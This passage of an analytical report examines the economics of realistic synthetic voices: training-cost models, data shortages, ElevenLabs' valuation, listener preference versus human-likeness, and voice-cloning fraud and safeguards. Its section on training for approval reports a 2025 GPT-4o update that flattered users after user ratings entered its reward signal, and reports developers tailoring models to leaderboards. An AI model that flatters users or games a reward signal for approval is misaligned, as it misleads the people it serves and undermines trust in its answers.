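The constants *a* and *b* describe how efficiently the training method uses parameters and data. Adding only parameters or only data achieves nothing. This is stricter than real scaling laws, where one can partly replace the other, but it makes the required computing easy to calculate. With α and β both at 0.3, a 10% gain in quality requires 1.1^(1/0.3), or about 1.37, times as many parameters and as much data. Training takes about 6*nd* operations, so computing increases by 1.37 × 1.37, or about 1.9 times. Doubling quality would take about 100 times as much computing. In some of the estimates that Hao and Merrill cite, the exponents are nearer 0.2, and at that value a 10% gain would take 2.6 times as many parameters and as much data, or about 6.7 times as much computing.

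Producing *t* tokens for customers takes a further 2*nt* operations. If a dollar buys *E* operations, the developer's profit is:

t[ωf(q) − δt] − (6nd + 2nt)/E

For a given model, profit is highest when the developer sells this many tokens:

t = [ωf(q) − 2n/E] / 2δ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the most anyone would pay is $10 per million tokens, the model costs $2 per million to run, and the developer must cut the price by $1 for every 100 trillion tokens it sells. Suppose also that a model 10% better would raise the highest price to $11. Because the better model has 37% more parameters, it costs 37% more to run.

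| | Current model | 10% better |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost per million tokens | $2.00 | $2.75 |
| Best price per million tokens | $6.00 | $6.87 |
| Tokens sold | 400 trillion | 413 trillion |
| Profit before training costs | $1.60 billion | $1.70 billion |

The improvement brings in an extra $102 million. Training the better model costs 1.9 times as much as training the current one, so the improvement is worthwhile only if the current model cost less than about $115 million to train. If a dollar bought twice as much computing, the same improvement would bring in about $290 million and be worthwhile if training the current model cost up to about $330 million at the lower computing prices.

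If a developer has plenty of data and is limited only by the cost of computing, cheaper computing makes larger models worthwhile, so the developer may spend more on training even though each operation costs less. If γ is zero, the upper limit on profitable training spending rises in proportion to *E*. If γ is −1, the limit rises by a factor of 3.6 when *E* doubles.

The result reverses when data is limited. A developer that has already used all its data gains nothing from a model larger than the data can support, so when computing becomes cheaper, it trains the same model and keeps the savings. The pace of improvement therefore depends on the supply of recordings or text, and spending more on chips has no effect. If the amount of data doubles and α equals β, the best model is twice as large and takes four times as much computing to train.

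Hao and Merrill compared their limits with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Each year, the computing used for training was growing about fivefold, hardware efficiency was growing by 37%, and training methods were becoming three times as efficient. They concluded that this growth was too fast to be profitable if γ was zero, which they consider a reasonable though uncertain default. It could be profitable if γ was about −0.77, meaning that a doubling of quality reduces the value of the next unit by only 15%. If developers are short of data, the growth is too fast for any γ.

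However, the fivefold figure counts operations, while the limits in their theory apply to dollars. If each dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations every year, fivefold growth in computing requires spending to grow by a factor of about 3.65 a year. The same formula then gives a γ of about −0.62, which means that doubling quality reduces the value of the next unit by 23%. Spending growth would also be within their separate limit of 4.11 for a γ of zero, but that limit is probably too loose, since their formula for other values gives about 1.4 as γ approaches zero. The corrected comparison still suggests that current growth is justified only if the value of additional quality falls slowly, but it allows a faster fall than the published comparison does.

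The theory also assumes a monopolist, which makes it hard to apply to companies with close rivals. A rival can push the price down, leaving less money for training. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its market share in 12 weeks, so a developer has little time to recover its costs. But a developer that stops improving may lose its customers altogether, a danger a monopolist doesn't face. It could therefore be rational for a developer to spend more than a monopolist would, even if the whole industry earned less as a result.

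Hao and Merrill also treat data as free and measure quality by how well a model predicts text. A voice company has to pay for many of its recordings, and a lower loss doesn't necessarily make a voice more realistic. Their results are therefore more useful for understanding investment in the language models behind voice agents than for estimating how much ElevenLabs should spend on its next voice.

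### The shortage of recorded conversation

Recordings of people reading aloud are plentiful, but full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, need recordings of conversations. Each speaker should be on a separate track so that the model can learn what one person does while the other is talking. *DialogueSidon* (2026) contrasts the millions of hours used for the largest speech models with the 2,000 hours in Fisher, a collection of American telephone calls with separate tracks. *SoulX-Duplug* (2026) describes a high-quality, open 15-hour collection in Chinese and English.

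Lu and colleagues argue that this shortage limits natural conversation more than model design does. Public recordings contain little sustained simultaneous speech, and none of the systems they examined handled it reliably. They also point out that Moshi, an early full-duplex model, learned turn-taking in the training stage that used Fisher. However, Moshi's developers didn't report how the model performed without Fisher, so it's unclear how much those recordings contributed.

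Researchers have found a way to make more data from ordinary recordings. For *DuplexChat*, Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) collected podcasts, used software to work out who was speaking when, selected two-person conversations, and separated the voices onto different tracks. This produced 282,634 hours in English, about 140 times as much as the Fisher corpus, and 132,723 hours in Japanese. They found turn-taking patterns like those in human conversation.

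Podcasts are an imperfect substitute for private conversation, because the speakers know they have an audience. Voices are also hardest for software to separate when people talk at once, so the new recordings may be least reliable where Lu and colleagues found the biggest gap. Still, the recordings show that developers can get some of the missing data by paying for computing instead of recording sessions. In Hao and Merrill's terms, this raises the limit on data and makes a larger model worth training.

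Voice agents could provide even more audio. ElevenLabs' agents hold 15 million conversations a week, or 250,000 hours of audio if the average call lasts only a minute. But one of the speakers is a machine, so the calls can't show how two people talk to each other. They are better evidence of when callers interrupt, lose patience or fail to understand. Privacy rules and customers' contracts may also restrict their use.

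Another solution is to design models that need less of the scarce data. *SoulX-Duplug* uses a separate component to decide when a system should speak, so the main model can learn from turn-by-turn conversations, which are easier to obtain. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that high-quality text is also often so scarce that developers train on the same material several times. Standard scaling laws assume that a model sees each piece of text only once, so they can overstate what a larger budget will achieve.

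### Investment in ElevenLabs

Investors have offered voice companies far more money than a single training run requires. ElevenLabs was valued at $9 million at its first funding round in 2022 and at $3.3 billion by January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Voice AI startup ElevenLabs more than triples valuation in $500M round* (2026). Its valuation reached $11 billion in February 2026 and $22 billion in September. In November, Stanciuc reported early talks about a funding round at a $33 billion valuation, planned for the first quarter of 2027.

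The table compares the three most recent figures with ARR from about the same time. The final row depends on talks that may not lead to a deal and on the unconfirmed revenue figure for November.

| Date | Valuation | ARR | Valuation divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $11 billion | $330 million | 33 |
| September 2026 | $22 billion | $600 million | 37 |
| November 2026 (talks) | $33 billion | $700 million | 47 |

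The valuation has risen faster than revenue, so investors are paying more for growth they expect. According to Stanciuc's figures, the price under discussion is high even for this industry. The video company Synthesia was worth about 29 times its yearly revenue in January.

A higher valuation doesn't necessarily give a company more to spend. Tech.eu's *ElevenLab’s valuation doubles to $22BN, as completes $300M employee tender offer* (2026) explains that the sellers in September's $300 million deal were employees and existing investors, so the money went to them. The deal may have helped ElevenLabs keep its researchers by letting them turn shares into cash, but it didn't pay for model training. February's round, by contrast, raised $500 million for the company. ElevenLabs said it would use the money to expand its platform for voice agents, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than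 Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026) also mentions tools for customer support, training and sales. Only part of the investment is therefore likely to go towards making voices sound more human.

ElevenLabs also plans to increase its training capacity almost tenfold. With exponents of 0.3, ten times as much computing could support a model with 3.2 times as many parameters, trained on 3.2 times as much data, and raise quality by about 41%. Under the same formula, a larger model would bring no gain if the company could find no more useful data. Its researchers could also use the extra capacity to test more designs, which may matter more for sound quality than training one very large model.

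Money alone doesn't explain ElevenLabs' success against much larger companies. In Sequoia Capital's interview *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, the ElevenLabs chief executive credits the company's focus on audio while frontier developers worked on many kinds of AI at once. Sequoia led the February round and has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation fits the specialists' lead in the Speech Arena.

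### Losses and the fall in AI shares

Frontier developers depend much more on outside money. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent roughly $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. A company can do this for years if investors expect large profits later, but it has to cut spending or raise prices if they stop expecting them.

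Some investors became more cautious that autumn. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, 2026). Reuters linked the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible limits on data centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, 2026).

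Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares, but don't immediately reduce training budgets. Stanciuc reported the talks about ElevenLabs' $33 billion valuation almost three weeks after the November fall, and said some investors wanted the funding round to start sooner. She also noted that Anthropic had raised $107.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors were still willing to finance leading AI companies, though weaker ones may have found it harder to raise money.

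If investment dried up, the models already on sale would still work, and developers could still use published research and open-weight models. Voice companies would be less exposed than frontier developers, because a new voice model can be much cheaper to train. ElevenLabs' annual recurring revenue is already larger than the amount it raised in February, so it could fund some research from sales, depending on its other costs.

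Voice agents would be more vulnerable, because most rely on frontier language models. To eliminate its third-quarter loss through higher prices alone, OpenAI would have had to charge about twice as much, assuming customers still bought the same amount. Voice companies could switch to cheaper or open-weight models, as many already use small ones, but their agents might then handle difficult requests less well. A long funding shortage could therefore slow progress in conversation while the sound of synthetic voices continued to improve.

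## Where what sells and what sounds human differ

The fourth premise is that realism is part of the quality buyers reward. Listening tests have provided little evidence on this, because researchers rarely ask listeners whom they would rather talk to.

### The same replies, judged in two ways

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) compared the two judgements directly. It used 120 replies from calls in which actors improvised as customer-service representatives for airlines, banks, hotels and similar businesses. Six commercial TTS systems then spoke the same words, each in eight of its stock voices. The systems received only the text of each reply and no information about the conversation. The researchers passed all the recordings through a simulated telephone line, partly to reduce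 differences in audio quality between the actors and the machines.

The 654 listeners heard the customer's previous remark and then two versions of the reply. About half of them said which agent sounded more like a real person (human-likeness), and the others said which one they would prefer to talk to (conversational preference). When a system was compared with the actor's own recording, listeners chose the system as more human 19% of the time but preferred to talk to it 36% of the time. Those rates correspond to Elo leads for the actors of about 250 and 100 points. Listeners preferred to talk to the most popular system, Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, over the actor 49% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly eight points, but no system came close to the actors on human-likeness.

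Some of the rise from 19% to 36% may reflect varied tastes. If listeners disagree more about whom they like than about who sounds real, the result moves towards 50%. But varied tastes can't explain why the systems ranked differently on the two questions. Girard and colleagues tested and rejected the explanation that listeners were just less consistent on one question. The table shows how often listeners would choose each of four systems over an average one.

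| System | As more human | To talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime Coda | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram Aura-2 | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs v4 Turbo | 51% | 61% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 33% | 49% |

Cartesia came first on preference and almost tied with Rime for first on human-likeness, while OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts came last on both. The changes for Rime, Deepgram and Google were statistically clear, but ElevenLabs' rise could be due to chance.

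Girard and colleagues also tried three programs that predict listeners' ratings of naturalness. All three rated the actors below every machine, and none reliably predicted listeners' preferences. With UTMOS and UTMOSv2, listeners were less likely to judge the higher-scoring clip the more human one. A developer that trained its voices to raise these scores could therefore make them sound less human.

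### Why earlier clones seemed to match people

These results appear to contradict the 2025 experiments in which listeners judged commercial voice clones to be human about as often as real recordings. Listeners in those experiments heard one clip at a time, the speech was read or acted, and the synthetic voices copied particular people. Girard and colleagues had listeners compare pairs of clips directly, and used replies from a call and stock voices.

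Direct pairs make differences easier to notice, and signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much this should matter. Suppose that each clip gives listeners an impression of humanness, and that these impressions follow a bell curve, with people's average *d* standard deviations above the machines'. A listener who hears a single clip says "human" if the impression passes some threshold. A listener who hears a pair picks the clip with the stronger impression. Let *H* be the share of human clips that listeners call human, *M* the same share for machine clips, and Φ(*z*) the proportion of a standard bell curve below *z*. Then:

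d = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(M)

share of pairs in which listeners pick the machine = Φ(−d/√2)

| Single-clip experiment | ElevenLabs voices | Predicted share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Varadhan and colleagues | Clones | 49% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones | 47% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 30% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic | 22% |

Pairing alone should not turn a near-tie into 19%. But the prediction for generic voices is close to what Girard and colleagues found, so the use of stock voices probably explains much of the difference. Generic and stock voices aren't exactly equivalent, because Lavan and colleagues used software to invent their generic voices, whereas a company may build a stock voice from an actor's recordings.

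The conversation around a clip also matters. *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025) describes a test by the voice company Sesame of its own model against human recordings, which came from the same collection of acted speech that Varadhan and colleagues used. Eighty people heard the model and human clips in pairs. When they heard the clips without context and were asked which felt more like human speech, they had no clear preference. When they first heard the previous 90 seconds of conversation and were asked which clip was the more appropriate continuation, they consistently favoured the human recording. The question changed along with the context, so the test can't separate the two effects. But it shows that a voice can match a person in isolated clips and still respond to a conversation less well.

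Spontaneous speech is even harder to imitate. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played real recordings from meetings alongside clones saying the same words, and asked three listeners to pick the real one. The best open system, Qwen3-TTS, fooled them in 35.6% of pairs. XTTS fooled them in 6% and F5-TTS in 1%, whereas the single-clip results from Varadhan and colleagues would predict about 30% and 35%. The listeners noticed that real speakers varied their pace within a sentence, while clones usually kept a steady one. They also relied on background voices and microphone noise, which only the real recordings contained, so the voices account for only part of the gap. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only three listeners, all from one workplace.

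These experiments suggest that commercial voice clones can match people in short clips of read or acted speech, but that stock voices do not match people when answering a customer. The later experiment is the better guide to what callers hear when a company uses a stock voice.

### What a seller gains from preference

Based on figures from Girard and colleagues, listeners would pick Rime over Google as more human in about 81% of comparisons, but would be evenly split on which one to talk to. A call centre that tries both and finds callers equally willing to stay on the line will probably buy the cheaper one, and Rime's spending on sounding more human would earn it nothing from that customer. Listeners would pick Rime over ElevenLabs as more human two-thirds of the time, but would prefer to talk to ElevenLabs 62% of the time.

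If making a voice sound more human no longer changes what callers do, a seller gains more by improving something that does. Developers in the earlier contest likewise invested in whatever most improved their chance of winning. A caller may prefer a warm, attentive agent to a bored one, even if the bored one sounds more like a human employee.

A seller can sometimes get listeners to prefer its system without training a new model. Girard and colleagues found that the variation among a system's own voices was about three-quarters as large as the variation between systems, on both questions. Deepgram's voices differed most on human-likeness. A voice one standard deviation above the company's average would beat an average Deepgram voice in about 70% of comparisons. A buyer might therefore gain as much by choosing another voice from the same catalogue as by changing supplier.

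Sellers already specialise in different qualities. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) presents results from Hume AI, which sells voice testing and collected 785,000 human ratings of text-to-speech systems. No system ranked in the top five in all eight groups of capabilities. A model that read out account numbers well could be poor at emotional speech, and a natural-sounding one could be less reliable with details. A bank would have good reason to choose the model that reads account numbers well, even if it conveys emotion poorly.

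People's stated preferences are still only indirect evidence of what they will buy. In the study by Girard and colleagues, half of the replies were 14 words or shorter, and the listeners had no problem of their own to solve. Human-likeness can also be worth a great deal when customers don't know they are talking to a machine, as the 2019 experiment with undisclosed sales bots showed.

### Quick replies and expressive voices

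A voice agent needs to answer quickly, which limits how much computation can go into how it speaks. ElevenLabs' *Understanding latency*, written when Eleven v3 was the company's most expressive model, explains that the Flash models generate short pieces of speech in about 75 milliseconds because they are smaller and use more approximations. Eleven v3 is larger and represents sound in more detail, which makes its speech more emotional but slower to generate. The company called this a "genuine tradeoff" that would not go away, and its *What is Eleven v3?* advised against using v3 for live conversation.

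The voice model causes only part of the delay. The agent's other stages also take time, a connection over the public internet typically adds 20 to 200 milliseconds, and an audio player may store half a second of sound before playing anything. If a company wants a reply within 800 milliseconds and everything else takes 650, the voice model has 150 milliseconds to start speaking. A faster language model or a smaller audio buffer would leave time for a more expressive voice without making the caller wait longer.

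Customers have often chosen speed over expressiveness. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write in their announcement of Eleven v4 that many businesses settled for agents that were competent but monotonous. They say that v4 Turbo, released alongside v4 in September 2026, combines speed with emotion. By the company's measurements, v4 Turbo typically starts speaking after about 150 milliseconds, compared with 262 to 814 for competing models. If these claims are right, ElevenLabs' earlier prediction was too pessimistic, and a new design weakened the trade-off between speed and emotion within months.

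But the trade-off has not disappeared. ElevenLabs' *Choosing the right model* still recommends the full v4 for audiobooks and video narration, and v4 Turbo or Flash for agents. Girard and colleagues tested v4 Turbo, which came second of the six systems on preference but only fourth on human-likeness. Speed played no part in those judgements, because the researchers prepared all the clips in advance. In a real call, giving up some expressiveness for speed may make the timing more realistic even if the voice sounds less so.

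### Assistants and companions

Text models have a similar split between usefulness and human-likeness. Developers first train a base model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared how closely the variation in models' writing matched the variation in human writing. A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall, and OpenAI's much older davinci-002, also a base model, did very well in English. One instruction-tuned model wrote some texts in nearly the same style when their styles should have differed. The models are old by current standards, but the results suggest that training a model to be a useful assistant can make its writing less human.

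This need not hurt an assistant's sales. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants it to be accurate and easy to read, and a consistent style helps them know what to expect. The Turing tests showed that an assistant's recognisable style is also partly its developer's choice.

Companion products have much more to gain from seeming personal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) explains that these products offer empathy instead of neutral answers, have no particular task to complete, and aim to sustain long relationships. It puts Character.AI's active users at 28 million. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) reports that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025.

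Rauh and colleagues examined the five most popular apps that focus on simulated relationships and allow extensive customisation. They followed a script for each app, from creating an account to buying and cancelling a subscription. All five presented their characters as highly human. Replika's character lives in a room that users can decorate and keeps a diary, as if its life continued while the app was closed. Paradot's characters have jobs, home cities and photo albums. The researchers also found design tricks in every app that encouraged people to spend more money or time. In this market, making a character seem like a person directly helps to sell subscriptions.

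Even companion chatbots don't need to seem human in every respect to appeal to users. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30 heavy users. Both groups liked human qualities such as emotional warmth and personal replies, as well as qualities no person has, such as constant availability and endless patience. Many formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot was human in any real sense. A companion that got tired or irritable would be more realistic but probably less popular.

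The two markets overlap. In the same interviews, some people described using Replika for help with writing and ChatGPT as a confidant. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social companion. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, it responded to complaints by temporarily restoring the model and making GPT-5 warmer. The developer of a general assistant can therefore also have a commercial reason to make it seem personal.

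### Training for approval

A GPT-4o update from a few months earlier shows how rewarding what users like can make a product worse. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that guide reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

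An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though each signal may be useful.

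OpenAI's checks before the release also failed to stop it. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' response. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments that help explain why users liked the update. Participants rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies, and had more trust in the model that produced them.

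Approval in a brief test is a poor guide to what keeps customers, as the quick withdrawal of the GPT‑4o update showed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could bring commercial incentives closer to what users need, but a model could satisfy people for years without sounding human.

Public leaderboards create a similar temptation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before it released Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

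Choosing the best of many scores raises a rating even if all the models are identical. If 27 copies of one model each receive a rating with a standard error of ten points, the highest will, on average, be about 20 points above the model's true rating by luck. That is about the same as the gap between first and fifth place in the November 2026 ranking. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, they received 1,069 and 1,052 points, a difference within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

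Arena replied that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It calculated that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would then remove the advantage. This is a good answer to the concern about luck, but it doesn't address developers tailoring models to voters. Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of the site's data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the related test used an AI judge and only 500 fixed questions, so the gain may not apply to its own rankings.

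Meta's Llama 4 is an example of tailoring a model to a leaderboard. The version that reached second place on LMArena gave longer, livelier answers full of emojis, while the version the public could download was more concise, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The site said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The leaderboard therefore rewarded a style that Meta didn't use in its main product. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* shows that developers could still test several versions privately by April 2026. Arena now marks scores from such tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and requires any model that appears on the site before its public launch to be identical to the one released.

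### What human-likeness and preference share

Despite these differences, improving one quality will often improve the other. Girard and colleagues found that listeners favoured faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses when judging both preference and human-likeness. A seller that fixes a slow, halting voice because customers dislike it should also make it sound more human. The system that ranked best on preference was close to the best on human-likeness, and one system ranked last on both. Girard and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people tended to find more human-sounding synthetic voices more likeable.

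The main exception was variation in pitch. With each extra standard deviation of variation, the odds of a clip being chosen rose by 25% more when listeners chose by preference than when they chose by human-likeness. A lively voice may suit customer service even if a real employee would sound flatter. These are correlations, so they don't prove that changing the pitch would change what listeners choose.

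For voices, this supports a weaker version of the fourth premise. Competition for customers should usually increase human-likeness, but by less than it increases preference, and some improvements won't make a voice sound any more human. The causes that preference and human-likeness share are also easier to see when a voice has obvious faults. Once the awkward pauses are gone, further gains in preference may depend more on warmth, energy or fit with the task.

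What sells and what sounds human overlap less for text assistants, where training for usefulness can make a model's writing less like a person's. Developers of AI companions have a stronger reason to improve commercial appeal and human likeness together, although their customers also pay for patience and availability that no human friend could offer.

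## Harm to third parties, and the limits set by law and reputation

Buyers and sellers largely decide how realistic synthetic speech becomes, but it also affects other people. A fraudster might clone a man's voice and use it to ask his mother for money. She loses her savings and he loses control of his voice, though neither has dealt with the voice company. Economists call harm to people who neither buy nor sell a product an external cost. Honest callers may be harmed too. In the experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners were more suspicious of real recordings when convincing clones were among them, so a relative in real trouble may find it harder to get help.

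### Why a market can produce too few safeguards

An example with invented numbers shows how an external cost distorts a company's choices. A voice-cloning company has 100,000 honest customers, and each sale is worth $20 a year to the company and the customer combined. A hundred fraudsters also subscribe, and each causes $10,000 of harm. The company could check that people have agreed to have their voices cloned, which would drive away 5% of honest customers and prevent 60% of the fraud. It could also spend $100,000 on a more realistic voice. That would add $3 to the value of each honest sale, but also make the fraudsters more convincing and raise the harm they cause by 30%.

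| Company's choice | Gain to company and honest customers | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current voice, no check | $2.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Current voice with check | $1.90 million | $0.40 million | $1.50 million |
| Better voice, no check | $2.20 million | $1.30 million | $0.90 million |
| Better voice with check | $2.09 million | $0.52 million | $1.57 million |

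The better voice without a check benefits the company and its customers most, but it is the worst choice once harm to others is included. If the company had to pay for about 15% of that harm, it would still build the better voice but would add the check, because the check would save it more in payments than it would lose in sales.

Making companies pay for harm can therefore increase safeguards without reducing realism, if the safeguards work. If the check prevented only 10% of the fraud, a company that had to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm would be better off keeping its current voice.

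### How much voice-cloning fraud there is

No official figure measures voice-cloning fraud in the United States. The closest figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Businesses lost another $30 million in 135 cases of AI-related email fraud, some of which may have involved a cloned voice asking for a payment.

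The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all the losses reported to it. Investment scams made up 71% of the $893 million. These scams can include faked celebrity voices, but criminals also use AI to write thousands of personalised messages, so most of the losses may have little to do with speech.

These figures could be too low or too high. The FBI warns that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But callers were pretending to be grandchildren long before voice cloning existed, and a victim may now blame AI for an ordinary impersonation.

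Many victims also never report a fraud. In *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. The group's estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency crime are also about seven times the reported losses, so it seems to assume that victims of AI fraud report it as often as other victims do. The same multiplier would raise the losses from distress scams to about $35 million.

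Broader figures measure impersonation but not how much of it uses AI. Americans made more than a million reports of imposter scams to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion (FTC, 2026). A survey in Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimated losses from all scams at $68 billion, more than four times the amount reported to the FTC.

A few large cases could greatly change the totals. An April 2026 letter from US Senator Margaret Hassan (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) describes a bank manager in Hong Kong who authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020 after hearing a clone of a client's voice. That is more than all the AI-related business email fraud reported to the FBI in 2025. The letter also cites a Deloitte forecast that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion a year in American fraud losses by 2027. The upper figure is about 45 times the AI-related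 losses reported to the FBI in 2025, so the forecast depends heavily on assumptions about growth and unreported crime.

The Hong Kong case also shows that criminals could profit from voice cloning well before today's models. Since listeners already miss many clones in short clips, a slightly more realistic voice may add little to the harm from a short call. Lower prices and easier tools could matter more. Hassan's letter cites research from September 2025 showing that people with limited skills and money could convert their own speech into a cloned voice during a live call. This lets a fraudster answer a victim's questions.

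### OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine

A company may limit a product because a scandal would damage the rest of its business. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company said it would not release the model widely for the time being, and mentioned the risks of imitating people's voices in an election year. A small group of partners could use it if they obtained the speaker's explicit consent and told listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI also added a hidden signal, or watermark, to the audio to show where it came from.

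OpenAI's decision to withhold voice cloning held back realism much less than it held back cloning. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024) explains that Voice Engine had powered ChatGPT's voice feature since September 2023 and six preset voices for developers since November 2023. OpenAI was therefore already earning money from the model's realism while it withheld the ability to copy anyone's voice. It also limited GPT-4o, its next voice model, to preset voices at general release, but continued to invest in spoken conversation, including GPT-Live.

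Other companies were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI announced its decision, and the technology has since become easier to obtain. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from a three-second recording, and anyone can download it. OpenAI's restraint may have kept its own tools out of some frauds, but criminals could still get cloning tools elsewhere.

OpenAI could also wait more easily than a specialist voice company could, because custom voices were a small addition to ChatGPT, whereas voice companies compete directly on cloning. Reputation probably influences companies most when they have a large business to protect and little to gain from the risky feature. Concern for reputation can also lead a company to add a label instead of delaying a release, as Google did in 2018 after criticism of Duplex, its telephone assistant.

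Politicians can add to the reputational pressure on companies. Senator Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED, asking how they verify consent, how many users they have banned for fraud and whether the public can detect their watermarks. ElevenLabs said it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses software and people to find violations. The other three companies did not immediately reply to Axios (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026).

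### Consent checks and blocked voices

Independent tests have found that many safeguards are weak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) tested whether voice-cloning tools could be used to make politicians appear to say false things. Speechify and PlayHT each produced convincing clones in 40 out of 40 attempts. Only ElevenLabs recognised and blocked the voices of American and British politicians, but it did not block those of major politicians from the European Union.

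In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. They relied on users' promises that they had the right to copy a voice. Descript and Resemble AI made unauthorised cloning harder, but NBC Miami reported that the testers easily got around Resemble's check and that only Descript's, which required a specific spoken statement of consent, was somewhat effective.

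A custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble and nothing at the other four companies. Hassan's letter mentions a New Hampshire resident who paid $5,000 to scammers alleged to have used AI to imitate voices. That payment was a thousand times ElevenLabs' price, so the price of a clone would hardly discourage anyone planning such a fraud.

A later test suggests that Speechify had not fixed these problems. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (July 2026) alleged that the company still relied on a checkbox for consent and asked users to read a script without verifying what they said. The testers also generated speech from known scam scripts and used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that told people not to vote. Speechify offered cloning from $19 a month. These are allegations from an advocacy group seeking an investigation, but they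 agree with the results of the two earlier tests.

Companies with weak safeguards have reached the top of the realism rankings. PlayHT had the highest fooling rate in the experiment by Varadhan and colleagues, and Speechify's Simba 3.2 led the Speech Arena in August 2026. Neither comparison took safeguards into account. Stronger safeguards don't seem to require a less realistic voice, since ElevenLabs blocked some politicians' voices and its fooling rate in the same experiment was not statistically different from PlayHT's.

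Blocking particular voices protects famous people much better than everyone else. ElevenLabs' "no-go" list covers hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. Such a list can prevent a fake celebrity endorsement for an investment scam, but it can't include everyone whose voice a scammer might clone to pose as a relative in distress. To prevent those scams, companies need a consent check that works for any voice.

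All these measures are weaker for open-weight models. A developer can ask users to obtain consent, but it can't supervise a model running on someone else's computer. If paid services became much stricter, some fraudsters would probably switch to free models. Stricter checks could still prevent fraud by people who lack the skill or patience to switch.

### Labelling rules in the European Union

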